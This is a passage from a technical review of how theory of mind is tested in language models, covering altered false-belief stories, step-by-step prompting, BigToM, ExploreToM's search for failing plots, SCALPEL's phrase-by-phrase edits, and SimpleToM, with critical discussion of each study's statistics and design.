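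Vicuna's results show why a high score on an altered story can mislead. It answered only 3 of 11 questions correctly on the unaltered stories but 9 of 13 on the transparent-container versions. A model that ignores beliefs and names the real contents would produce similar scores, because the real contents are the right answer when the container is transparent. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, with 13 of 14 correct on the unaltered stories and 1 of 14 on the transparent-container versions. Neither pattern suggests that the model works out what Esther can see.

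### When step-by-step prompting helps

Earlier results on step-by-step prompting were mixed. When Shapira and colleagues tried it on SocialIQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, davinci-003's score rose from 60% to 68%, but GPT-4's fell from 79% to 72%. On ToMi, GPT-4's score rose from 70% to 73%.

In the 2026 study, writing out the beliefs raised average accuracy by 22 points on the unaltered stories, but only from about 47% to about 48% across the ten altered classes. This widened the gap between the unaltered stories, where the models were already doing best, and the altered ones.

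Although the average change was small, accuracy rose by 25 points on untrustworthy testimony and by 12 on unrelated information. It fell by 12 points on automatic change and on conclusion from sentiment, and by 8 or 9 on unreadable labels and prepositions. Nickel and colleagues suggest that a detail near the start of a story, such as the fact that Charlie cannot read, has less influence as the model writes more steps. Accuracy also fell on many of the control questions, including those about what the container really held.

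The evidence that step-by-step prompting hurts performance is weaker than the evidence that it helps. For six combinations of model and class (counting the unaltered stories as a class), the confidence interval excludes zero in favour of step-by-step prompting. No interval on the false-belief questions excludes zero in the other direction. On conclusion from sentiment, the six models together got 30 of 80 questions right when answering directly and 20 of 80 when answering step by step. Four models did worse step by step, one did the same and one did better. This suggests that step-by-step prompting may hurt on this class, but the 80 answers concern only seven stories.

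### Do the answers follow from the written steps?

A model may write out one line of reasoning but reach its answer another way. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when the answer depends on it. Nickel and colleagues use their annotations to test faithfulness in two stages.

They first decide whether the model's list of beliefs is correct. The list has to follow an annotated list in order and end in the same belief, but it may skip repetitions. For Esther's paper bag, "unknown, vegetables" is correct. "Sweets, vegetables" ends in the right belief but is incorrect, because Esther had no reason to think of sweets before she read the label.

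They then measure how often correct lists and correct answers go together, using the phi coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

Here $n_{11}$ is the number of questions on which both the list and the answer are right, $n_{00}$ the number on which both are wrong, $n_{10}$ the number on which only the list is right, and $n_{01}$ the number on which only the answer is right. The denominator contains the total numbers of right lists, wrong lists, right answers, and wrong answers. A value of 1 means that the list and the answer are always right or wrong together, and 0 means that whether one is right is unrelated to whether the other is.

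Nickel and colleagues count a model as faithful if it scores 0.4 or higher. Llama-3 (0.58), Llama-2 (0.55), DBRX (0.49) and Mixtral (0.43) met this threshold, while Vicuna (0.34) and Yi (0.31) did not. The researchers also checked whether step-by-step prompting helps even when the list is wrong, which they call a placebo effect, and found one only in Mixtral. They conclude that the models mostly follow the steps they write and fail because those steps are wrong, so better reasoning should produce better answers.

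The correlation does not support so strong a conclusion. A correct list ends with the same belief the question asks for, so a model that merely avoids contradicting itself will get a high value. Models also get both the list and the answer right on easy stories, whether or not one causes the other. A direct test would change a step in the list and check whether the answer changes.

### What counts as robust

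Nickel and colleagues credit a model with "ostensible" theory of mind if it scores above 50% on the unaltered stories. They call its theory of mind "robust" if it scores above 50% in all ten altered classes, and "limited robust" if it does so in at least five. No model met the robust standard, and they report that only Llama-3 and DBRX reached the limited one.

The table does not support that claim under either reading of the rule. By the definition, a class counts only above 50%, so with direct prompting Llama-2 and DBRX qualify and Llama-3 does not. By the wording in the results section, exactly 50% is enough, so Llama-2, Mixtral, Llama-3 and DBRX all qualify.

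A bigger problem is that guessing between two answers would score 50% on average, and each class has only 8 to 14 false-belief questions. A program that guessed at random would score above 50% in at least five classes about one time in three. If exactly 50% were enough, it would succeed about 85% of the time. Reaching the limited level is therefore weak evidence of a model's ability. The full standard is much harder to reach by luck, but a model could still meet it while getting four in ten answers wrong in every class, which few people would call a robust understanding of other minds.

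The small number of questions also makes the results for single classes imprecise. Llama-3's direct score of 43% on transparent containers has a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 67%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 14 questions as independent when they come in pairs from seven stories. The researchers also discarded answers in the wrong format, which left some models with fewer questions than others. The broad fall in average scores is more reliable than the ranking of the classes.

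Nickel and colleagues write that models often exceed human baselines on classic tasks, but they did not test people on their own stories, which they list as a limitation. Without human scores, it is hard to tell whether a story is difficult or its expected answer is wrong. This matters most for "conclusion from sentiment", where the expected answer depends on an inference that Esther may or may not make.

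All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results, published in February 2026, describe an earlier generation. The researchers left out commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini so that others could reproduce the work. They also left out reasoning models because they could not control the format of those models' written steps, as their faithfulness measure requires. De Haan and colleagues did test reasoning models and found them more robust to altered stories, but did not credit the models with a new form of theory-of-mind reasoning.

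## Stories generated from templates or found by automatic search

Nickel and colleagues wrote only seven basic plots by hand, whereas a program can produce thousands of stories without anyone choosing each one. Researchers at Stanford had a language model fill in a template, so that every false-belief story came with a true-belief control that differed by one sentence. A group led by researchers at Meta wrote a program that searches possible plots for ones that a chosen model gets wrong.

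### One sentence that decides what the protagonist knows

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) presents BigToM, a collection of stories built from a causal template. The template divides a story into causally linked parts, in which perceptions lead to beliefs, and beliefs and desires lead to actions. GPT-4 then wrote one sentence for each part.

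In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The next sentence, the knowledge cue, is the only difference between the two versions.

| | True-belief version | False-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cue | "Noor sees her coworker swapping the milk" | "Noor does not see her coworker swapping the milk" |
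| What Noor believes is in the pitcher | almond milk | oat milk |
| What Noor will do | go back to the fridge for oat milk | make the drink with the milk in the pitcher |

The template supports three kinds of question. A forward belief question gives the cue and asks what Noor believes, and a forward action question gives the cue and asks what she will do. A backward belief question leaves out the cue, describes what Noor does, and asks what she believes.

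Each of the three kinds of question has a true-belief and a false-belief version. Some versions of the story state Noor's initial belief ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk"), and some replace the swap with a harmless event, such as a musician starting to play. This gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ conditions. A 25th condition tests only what Noor believes at the start. With 200 completed templates, BigToM has 5,000 items.

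The stories with a harmless event test whether an extra sentence confuses a model, but they are easier than they seem. In one, a baker listens to a street musician, and the question is whether he believes his oven is hot or has cooled in a power cut. The story doesn't mention a power cut, so only the first answer fits. Davinci-003, GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 all scored 98% or 99% on the belief questions for these stories.

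### Opposite errors about belief and action

A model that overlooked the swap would answer "oat milk" in both versions and be right about the false belief for the wrong reason. Gandhi and colleagues therefore credit a false-belief answer only if the model also gets the matched true-belief version right. Guessing between the two options would get both versions right 25% of the time. The table gives the results when the story states the first belief and the model sees no solved examples.

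| Model | Belief: true | Belief: false | Belief: both | Action: true | Action: false | Action: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-65B | 43% | 72% | 41% | 76% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) | 27% | 98% | 25% | 96% | 31% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35% | 95% | 31% | 97% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 1.3 | 62% | 97% | 59% | 99% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 55% | 94% | 52% | 96% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 91% | 99% | 90% | 98% | 92% | 90% |

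Davinci-003 answered 98% of the false-belief questions correctly, but it also tended to say that Noor believed the pitcher held oat milk when she had watched the swap. On the action questions it made the opposite mistake and had Noor act as if she knew about the swap when she didn't. It had been similarly inconsistent about Ullman's transparent bag.

Much of the trouble with the belief questions came from the sentence stating Noor's first belief. The sentence is redundant, since Noor filled the pitcher herself, and it doesn't change any of the correct answers. Without it, davinci-003 scored 82% on both the true-belief and false-belief versions. Adding it lowered the true-belief score to 27%. The model seems to have repeated the belief stated in that sentence.

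GPT-4 did well on both forward questions. Gandhi and colleagues compared the models with 20 people, and describe GPT-4 as close to them on beliefs and equal or slightly better on actions. The backward questions were harder for both people and models. People scored 82% on the true-belief versions and 72% on the false-belief ones. GPT-4 scored 62% and 77%, but got both versions right only 40% of the time. The 72% may also be a combined score for both versions, because Gandhi and colleagues say they score false-belief success that way. The backward questions also have less certain answers. If Noor goes back to the fridge for oat milk, she probably saw the swap, but she might just need more milk.

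### Errors in the generated stories

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* tests GPT-4 on stories that GPT-4 wrote, which looks circular, but neither GPT-4 nor Claude 2 did noticeably better on its own stories. An appendix reports results on a smaller set of 750 items that Claude 2 wrote. GPT-4 scored 86% on both sets, while Claude 2 scored 68% on its own stories and 71% on GPT-4's.

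The quality of the stories is a bigger concern. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the items contain commonsense errors, but even some of the examples they print are doubtful. In one, dense fog cuts visibility on a mountain trail, and the hiker "does not notice" it. In another, the wind blows away a parcel with a book Azola ordered, and a neighbour puts a parcel with a scarf in its place. Azola then "retrieves the original package with the book", and the expected answer is that she believes "the package" contains a scarf. A reader who takes "the package" to mean the one she retrieved will choose the book.

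Hand-written stories have problems too. When Gandhi and colleagues asked 200 people to rate stories for clarity and coherence on a five-point scale, BigToM's stories averaged about a quarter of a point higher than a sample written by researchers. Within that sample, Kosinski's original stories averaged 4.4 and Ullman's altered versions averaged 3.8.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) later found incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM. They had 510 online participants re-annotate 600 items and kept only the 249 with more than 90% agreement. The other 351 were not necessarily faulty, because people also disagree about sound but hard questions. On the 249, GPT-4o scored 98% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 96%. The filtered set is more trustworthy, but it can no longer distinguish between strong models, even those from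 2024.

### A program that tracks who knows what

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the language model a smaller role. In its system, ExploreToM, a language model suggests the characters, rooms, objects, opaque containers and topics of conversation. An ordinary program then assembles the plot and computes the answers.

A plot is a sequence of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object to another container or room, change its state (by salting an apple, for example), tell others a fact, or chat about a topic. They can talk privately or to everyone in the room. Characters can also end up knowing different things because someone watches an action in secret, or is in the room but too distracted to notice it.

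The program keeps a record of the facts, of what each person believes, and of what each person thinks everyone else believes. Every action has a rule for updating these records. Suppose that Beth leaves the kitchen, and let $W$ be the set of people in the kitchen at that moment, including Beth. If $b(p)$ is where person $p$ believed Beth to be before she left, the updated belief is

$$b'(p) = \begin{cases} \text{not in the kitchen} & \text{if } p \in W \\ b(p) & \text{if } p \notin W \end{cases}$$

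People outside the kitchen keep their old belief. Those in $W$ also assume that everyone else in $W$ knows Beth has gone and that nobody outside does.

The program reads the answers directly from these records. In one published example, David and Sarah enter a study, Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet, and David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. David will look in the cabinet, but Sarah never left, so she will look in the chest. GPT-4o was right about David and Mark but said Sarah would look in the cabinet. It treated a character who knew the truth as if she were mistaken, much as davinci-003 had done with Ullman's stories.

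### Searching for plots that a model gets wrong

ExploreToM builds each plot three actions at a time, using a method called A* search to decide which partial plot to extend. It gives a partial plot $s$ the score

$$f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$$

and extends plots with low scores first. Here $g(s)$ is the proportion of questions about the plot that the target model answers correctly, so the search prefers plots that the model gets wrong. The other term steers the search towards plots that meet the researchers' requirements, such as three people and two rooms:

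$$h(s) = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{m}{P}\right)$$

The program tries $P$ random continuations of the plot, and $m$ of them meet the requirements. Sclar and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $P = 50$.

Suppose the target model answers 50% of the questions about one partial plot correctly, and 10 of the plot's 50 continuations meet the requirements. The plot's score is $0.5 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.58$. A plot with 60% accuracy whose continuations all qualify scores $0.60$, so the program extends the first plot, which has the lower score. Since $h$ is at most 0.1, the score depends mostly on the model's accuracy.

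A language model can then turn the finished list of actions into a more natural story, one action at a time, and check that the characters' beliefs haven't changed. This step introduces mistakes. A human annotator agreed with the program's answers to 99% of 100 questions about 12 lists, but only 89% of 100 questions about 12 rewritten stories. Sclar and colleagues therefore test models on the plain lists and use the rewritten stories only for training.

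Checking the answers matters more here than for an ordinary dataset. A model that answers correctly will appear to fail a question whose official answer is wrong, so the search would tend to collect such questions. The 99% is reassuring because the annotator checked plots that the search had already selected, though 12 is a small sample. That figure also doesn't show how often ordinary readers would answer questions about these plots correctly.

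### Scores on stories chosen for failure

Sclar and colleagues ran the search separately against GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. They divided the plots into 18 categories by the actions allowed, with 90 plots in each. The first three rows of the table cover only questions about what one character believes or will do, which the search targeted. The last two use random samples that also include questions about what one character thinks another believes. (The averages in the third row are unweighted.)

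| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the 18 categories | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest of the 18 categories | 77% | 75% | 53% |
| Average of the 18 categories | 38% | 30% | 25% |
| Random sample of plots chosen against this model | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Random samples of plots chosen against the other two | 68% and 74% | 60% and 68% | 32% and 32% |

The scores highlighted in the abstract, 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama, are from each model's worst category, on plots selected because that model did badly on them. Like Ullman's eight hand-picked stories, these plots show that a model can fail but not how often it fails.

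Selecting the stories a model does worst on can produce a low score even when the model has no particular weakness. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on every kind of story, with its errors falling at random, and each story has ten questions. It would average about 49% on the worst of 50 stories, but 80% on new questions about the same story. ExploreToM does not simply keep the worst of 50 independent stories, so this example does not estimate its bias, but the same effect lowers its scores.

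Two of the study's results show this effect. The search had picked all the plots for difficulty, but GPT-4o scored 7 to 13 points higher on those chosen against the other models than on those chosen against itself. When a language model rewrote the plots as natural stories, Llama's average accuracy rose from about 49% to 61%. Sclar and colleagues attribute this partly to rewriting that made characters' beliefs more explicit. But the categories with the lowest accuracy tended to improve most. One rose from 12% to 73%, while another that started at 75% reached only 82%. We would expect this if some of the original failures depended on the exact wording, as with Ullman's double space.

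The A* method itself contributed little. Using the same computing budget, Sclar and colleagues also generated plots without it and kept the hardest. The A* plots were only two percentage points harder than these, though they were shorter.

Measuring how often a model fails would require a random sample of stories. But when Sclar and colleagues generated plots at random from moving objects, entering and leaving, all the characters had the same beliefs in 69% to 87% of them, depending on the number of people and moves, so most would not test theory of mind. Sampling at random from only the plots in which the characters' beliefs differ would give a better estimate, but they do not report model accuracy on such a sample.

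### Many failures did not require telling characters apart

Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if its answer depends on which character it is about. About half of the questions were interesting. GPT-4o got 58% of these right and 37% of the others, and Llama and Mixtral showed similar gaps.

The difference was largest in the category where GPT-4o scored 9% overall. There it scored 58% on the interesting questions and 9% on the rest. A quarter of the questions in that category were interesting, so these two scores cannot average to 9%, and the two tables must count questions differently. GPT-4o's most quoted failure therefore seems to come mainly from questions on which all the characters would agree.

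Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble tracking events, which is a prerequisite for tracking beliefs. That is plausible, but the uninteresting questions are still about what a character believes or will do. A model that tends to treat characters as mistaken would also get them wrong, as GPT-4o did with Sarah. Comparing these answers with answers to factual questions about the same plots would help separate the two explanations.

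### What training on generated stories teaches

Because ExploreToM can produce large numbers of stories with answers, Sclar and colleagues also used it for training. They fine-tuned (further trained) the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions about generated stories, then evaluated it on other researchers' tests. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, the older set of transfer stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs. The gain on BigToM was smaller, from 75% to 81%, and the score on FANToM, a test built from long conversations, stayed near zero. Sclar and colleagues attribute the FANToM result to the conversations being much longer than any of the training stories.

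The largest gains came on the tests most like the training material. In ToMi stories, characters only enter, leave and move objects, and the model had trained on all of these actions. It could have learned a narrow procedure, such as naming the last place the object was moved to while the character was in the room. This gives the right answer in such stories and is close to how a person would reason about them, so the ToMi score cannot show whether the model learned anything more general.

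Sclar and colleagues tested one alternative explanation, that the model had merely become familiar with the format. They trained five versions on different mixtures of stories and found that a high ToMi score required a large share of stories in which characters' beliefs differ, so familiarity with the format was not enough. But more of the answers to questions about those stories contradict the facts, so the training may have taught the model to give such answers more often.

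A stronger test would leave one kind of knowledge cue out of training and use it only in the test. The researchers could have run this test, because they left secret watching and distraction out of the training stories. But for their own new plots, they report only that the model handled more people and more actions. They also do not report results on Ullman's transparent containers or unreadable labels, which do not appear in ExploreToM's stories.

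Even one solved example can raise scores greatly. In BigToM, Claude 1.3 got both versions of the action question right 42% of the time without an example, 93% with one, and 100% when the example included written reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the pattern of that reasoning is enough to solve most of their items. Ullman had declined to publish a story generator for a similar reason.

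*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) describes PDDL-MIND, a tool that substantially improved models' scores by using a formal planning language to parse each story and track its events. The paper argues that if such a tool solves a test, the test may mainly measure parsing and tracking. ExploreToM's answer key comes from a similar kind of tracking. Keeping track of who saw what is arguably a large part of reasoning about beliefs, but these stories leave out much of the rest, such as deciding whether a person would trust a label or a friend.

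### A later generator

In *OSCToM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) trained a story generator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Every story must contain a false belief. Most of the reward is for nesting beliefs deeply and including a character who knows that someone else is mistaken, like Mark in Kosinski's cat story.

The reward comes from small classifiers that estimate how difficult a story is. This avoids choosing stories because a particular model failed them, but it depends on complicated stories being good tests of theory of mind. Srishty and colleagues do not report any human check of the stories and say that future versions should include stronger audits.

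They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 of these stories and compared its 76% on FANToM with ExploreToM's 0.2%. The two studies almost certainly scored the test differently, because the untuned Llama model gets 66% in theirs and 0.3% in ExploreToM. In their own results, training raised scores by 10 points on FANToM, 15 on ToMi and 4 on BigToM. The score on Hi-ToM fell from 68% to 65%, although that test covers nested beliefs, where this training should have helped most.

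## Editing the story step by step to find why models fail

A search for hard stories, like ExploreToM's, finds failures without showing what causes them. To look for the cause, researchers can take a story the model fails and add one phrase at a time until it answers correctly. They have done this mainly with Ullman's transparent-container story. If the model answers correctly once the story says that Sam looks at the bag, it probably had not inferred this from the earlier version.

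### Four explanations for one wrong answer

Ullman, and later Shapira and colleagues, suspected that models match a story to familiar ones and give the usual answer, which here is the contents named on the label.

Another possibility is that the model follows the story but misses one of the unstated steps between the plastic and the belief. For this reason, Ma and colleagues objected that the story may test knowledge of objects more than theory of mind. They also classified the errors in three OpenAI models' free answers to unaltered stories, and their results show that wrong answers can mean different things. In 194 of davinci-003's 205 classified errors, the model credited a character with knowledge the character didn't have. GPT-4 did this in only 33 of its 89 errors. In 45 it declined to infer a belief, and in 11 it made up details or contradicted the story. Some of the refusals may have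 been sensible, because the contents questions begin "After Juanita opened the bag" and ask what she would expect to find in it, when she would already know.

The false label itself may also influence the model's answer, especially when it comes last. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point to a story about a hard drive of audio files. The story introduces the false label with "Yet, confusingly", which may lead a reader to expect that somebody will be confused. The protagonist's boss then tells her to ignore the label, and the expected answer is that she ignores it. They also cite Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that training models to be cooperative makes them pay too much attention to a false label. The paper does not test either idea experimentally.

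The last explanation is task demands. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability in 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For grammar, the more demanding test asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the less demanding one checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number analogies, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer.

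None of these tests involved beliefs, so applying the result to altered stories is an argument by analogy. Ullman had already used the less demanding method, comparing the probabilities of the next word, and davinci-003 still failed. If a task demand explains that failure, it must come from the story, not from how the model had to answer. Hu and colleagues suggest that the demand might be combining a physical fact, such as transparency, with what a character knows. They would hesitate to call trouble with this, in a model or a person, a lack of theory of mind.

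These explanations can overlap. For example, a missed inference about plastic counts as a task demand if knowing about plastic is not part of theory of mind. But the explanations predict different effects from adding particular phrases to the story.

### Adding one phrase at a time

Pi and colleagues call their method SCALPEL, short for Selective Comparison of Adversarial Linguistic Prompts to Explain Lacunae. Their study, presented at the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, uses 14 transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues' dataset. In one, Anna opens the freezer and finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model must choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

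Most of the edits spell out an inference that a reader would normally make. Pi and colleagues ran each version of each story 20 times on GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) and GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613), so every percentage below comes from 280 answers. They set the temperature to 1, so the model samples its answer according to its probabilities and may answer differently each time. They also included reversed versions, with the contents and the label swapped.

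| Wording of the story | What the edit tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a transparent container" (no edit) | – | 22% | 20% |
| "a see-through container" | Does the model know the word "transparent"? | 19% | 20% |
| A transparent container "that anyone can see inside of" | Does it infer that people can see the contents? | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then "looks at the container" | Does it infer that she looks? | 37% | 40% |
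| Anna "looks carefully at the container", then reads the label | Does the order matter? | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks "and recognizes what is inside" | Does it infer that she recognises what she sees? | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks "and recognizes what it says" | Is the extra length enough? | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks "and visualizes what is inside" | Is any mention of her mental state enough? | not tested | 56% |

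Without an edit, both models scored about 20%, close to the 18.8% that Shapira and colleagues had found. Guessing would score 50%, so the models were strongly biased toward the label rather than guessing. Pi and colleagues report that GPT-4 got one scenario right every time without an edit, which means it averaged about 14% on the other 13.

### What each comparison rules out

Replacing "transparent" with "see-through" made no difference, and neither did adding that anyone can see inside. This is the best available evidence against explaining these two models' failures by ignorance of what transparent plastic is like. But the inferences depend on one another, so if a model misses two of them, supplying only one may not change its answer. The result shows that knowledge of transparency was not enough to produce the right answer, but not that the models had this knowledge. Pi and colleagues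 also leave open whether the models fully understand "transparent".

When the story stated that Anna looks at the container, GPT-4's score doubled to 40% and GPT-3.5's rose to 37%. Both models seem to have treated reading a label and looking at the container as separate events. Both scores remained below chance, so the models still chose the label more often than the contents.

Changing whether Anna reads the label or looks first tests whether the models favour whatever comes last. They scored about four points higher when she looked last, but that difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. When she looked first and the label came last, they still did much better than with no edit, so the label's position explains little of the original failure.

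A different comparison in the table suggests that the label does affect GPT-4's answers somewhat. The version in which Anna "recognizes what it says" is the version where she reads and then looks, plus a second reference to the label. This addition lowered GPT-4's score from 40% to 27%. Pi and colleagues instead compare the 27% with the 20% for the unedited story and conclude that the extra distance from the label helped slightly. A reader might also take the second reference as a hint that Anna cares about the label.

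Stating that she "recognizes what is inside" produced the largest gain, raising GPT-4's score from 40% to 90%. The equally long "recognizes what it says" scored 27%, so neither length nor the word "recognizes" can explain the gain.

Mentioning Anna's mental state might make the model pay more attention to her point of view. To test this, Pi and colleagues tried the phrase "visualizes what is inside", and the model scored 56%. They conclude that a reference to her mental state accounts for only part of the gain. But the control phrase is ambiguous, because a person can visualise something that isn't there. Anna might be picturing the jam named on the label or the ice cream in front of her, which may partly explain the 56% score.

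Pi and colleagues preregistered their main analyses but added the "it says" and "visualizes" versions after seeing the first results. By then OpenAI had retired that version of GPT-3.5, so they tested those two only on GPT-4. In their statistical analysis, they allowed some stories to be harder than others but assumed that an edit helps equally in all of them, which makes the differences look more certain than 14 stories can justify. More reassuringly, they report that the recognition phrase improved GPT-4's answers in 13 of the 14 scenarios, although those 13 include the one where GPT-4 already scored 100%.

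### Does the successful phrase repair an inference or give away the answer?

Pi and colleagues take the 90% as evidence that GPT-4 had failed to infer from "looks at" that Anna recognises the ice cream. They think the model can do the rest of the reasoning once the story includes this.

But someone who recognises what is inside a container knows what is inside it. Besides adding a perceptual step, the phrase therefore settles whether Anna trusts her eyes or the label, which was the other half of Ma and colleagues' objection, and nearly states her belief. The model still has to find the contents earlier in the story and infer from Anna's delight that she loves eating them. This requires inferring a desire from a belief, but no longer requires inferring the belief from what Anna sees, which is what made the story a test.

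The results therefore place GPT-4's main difficulty somewhere between Anna looking at the container and Anna knowing what it holds. They don't show whether the model fails to infer that she recognises the ice cream or assumes that she trusts the label anyway. A version in which she "sees the ice cream" but also reads the label would help separate these explanations, because it states what she perceives but not what she concludes. Another useful test would keep "recognizes what is inside" but leave out any mention of transparency. If GPT-4 still scored 90%, that phrase alone would explain the score.

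Pi and colleagues also use the gain to argue against pure matching. Their edited stories are no closer to Kosinski's originals than the unedited ones were, so resemblance to a familiar story should not have produced the gain. This counts against the simplest matching explanation, in which a model answers with the label whenever a story looks like a label story. A more flexible matching explanation is still possible, because Kosinski's stories included a sentence in which the protagonist opens the container and looks inside, and a model could have learned that such phrases go with the real contents.

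GPT-3.5's failures are harder to explain, because even with the recognition phrase it scored 54%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The phrase raised the stronger model's score by 69 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by only 32, whereas Hu and Frank's work might lead us to expect that removing a demand would help the weaker model more. The task-demand explanation could still be right, since GPT-3.5 may face other difficulties that the phrase doesn't remove, but one missing inference cannot explain both models' failures.

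SCALPEL covers only one of Ullman's alterations, and its explanation doesn't extend to all the others. When a friend tells Sam that the bag contains popcorn, she doesn't need to see or recognise anything, yet davinci-003 still answered that she would believe the label. The label's influence could explain that error, but not the one in the phone-call version of the cat story, which has no labels.

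### From what people see to what they believe

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in transfer stories. They separated the ability to work out who perceived each event from the ability to work out what someone believes given what they perceived. In one story, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar where some boots are in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry.

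They used 600 story-question pairs from ToMi, half with false beliefs and half with true ones. To test perception, they had models list who perceived what each sentence described. To test whether models could infer beliefs from perceptions, they gave them a correct version of this list and asked the original question. In a further test, they deleted every sentence describing something the character had not perceived, then asked the question. The table shows results on false-belief stories for the five models that took all the tests.

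| Model | Identifies who perceived each sentence | Answers from the ordinary story | Answers from the list of perceivers | Answers after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 92% | 60% | 61% | 97% |

Claude 3 Sonnet shows the clearest gap between inferring what characters perceive and inferring what they believe. It usually identified who had seen what, but it answered only 28% of the belief questions correctly, and 38% when given a correct list of who had seen what. Jung and colleagues conclude that models are good at inferring perceptions but poor at inferring beliefs from them. They attribute much of the difficulty to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information, because deleting the sentences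 about events the character hadn't seen raised the accuracy of every model in the table to at least 97%.

Llama's results fit this account less well. With the list, its score on false-belief stories fell from 80% to 32%, although the list contained the whole story and a large hint. Its score on true-belief stories rose from 45% to 81%. The list seems to have made Llama more likely to name the object's real location whether or not the character knew about it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o shifted in the same direction, though their losses on false-belief stories were small. The list came as structured data, with each sentence paired with a set of names, and this format may itself have added a task demand.

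Deletion has the same weakness as "recognizes what is inside". Once the sentence about the pantry is gone, the cupboard is the only place the boots have been, so the model can answer without using any information about Lucas. Jung and colleagues describe the shortened story as a simple true-belief scenario. In their printed examples, the deletion test also replaces the structured list with ordinary sentences, so the gain may come partly from the format. On true-belief stories, where there was little to delete, four of the five models did worse in this test than with the list. GPT-4o dropped from 85% to 66%, close to its score on the ordinary story.

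### From what people believe to what they do

A model may also work out a belief correctly and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what she sees or knows. The model must then answer whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

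Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories in ten kinds of everyday setting, including shops, second-hand sales and locked phones. Gu and colleagues kept only those that three trained annotators all judged valid. Guessing would score 50% on each question. A later revision of the paper added newer models, including some reasoning models.

| Model | Is Mary aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
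|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37% | 8% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 92% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 98% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

Most of these models recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould but often predicted that she would report it, as if she knew something she had no way of finding out. In the transparent-bag story, models made the opposite error and attributed a false belief to someone who could see the truth. Davinci-003 had made both errors on BigToM.

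The high awareness scores call for caution because SimpleToM has no true-belief controls. The main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 92%, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62%. The smaller model's higher score is more likely to reflect a tendency to answer "no" than better understanding. On the last question, the expected answer is always "reasonable", so a tendency to answer "not reasonable" would lower a model's score regardless of its understanding. A model may also answer "not reasonable" because paying for mouldy chips is a bad outcome, without considering what Mary knew when she decided to buy them.

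Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap by adding the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt. With this reminder, correct predictions of behaviour rose from 50% to 83% for GPT-4o, from 58% to about 90% for Llama-3.1-405B, and from 67% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Unlike the edits in SCALPEL, the reminder contained only a conclusion the model had already reached. The models had the relevant fact about Mary but were not using it. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder may also have worked by signalling that awareness matters. Accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable rose to 84% for Claude with the reminder, but only to 42% for GPT-4o and 26% for Llama.

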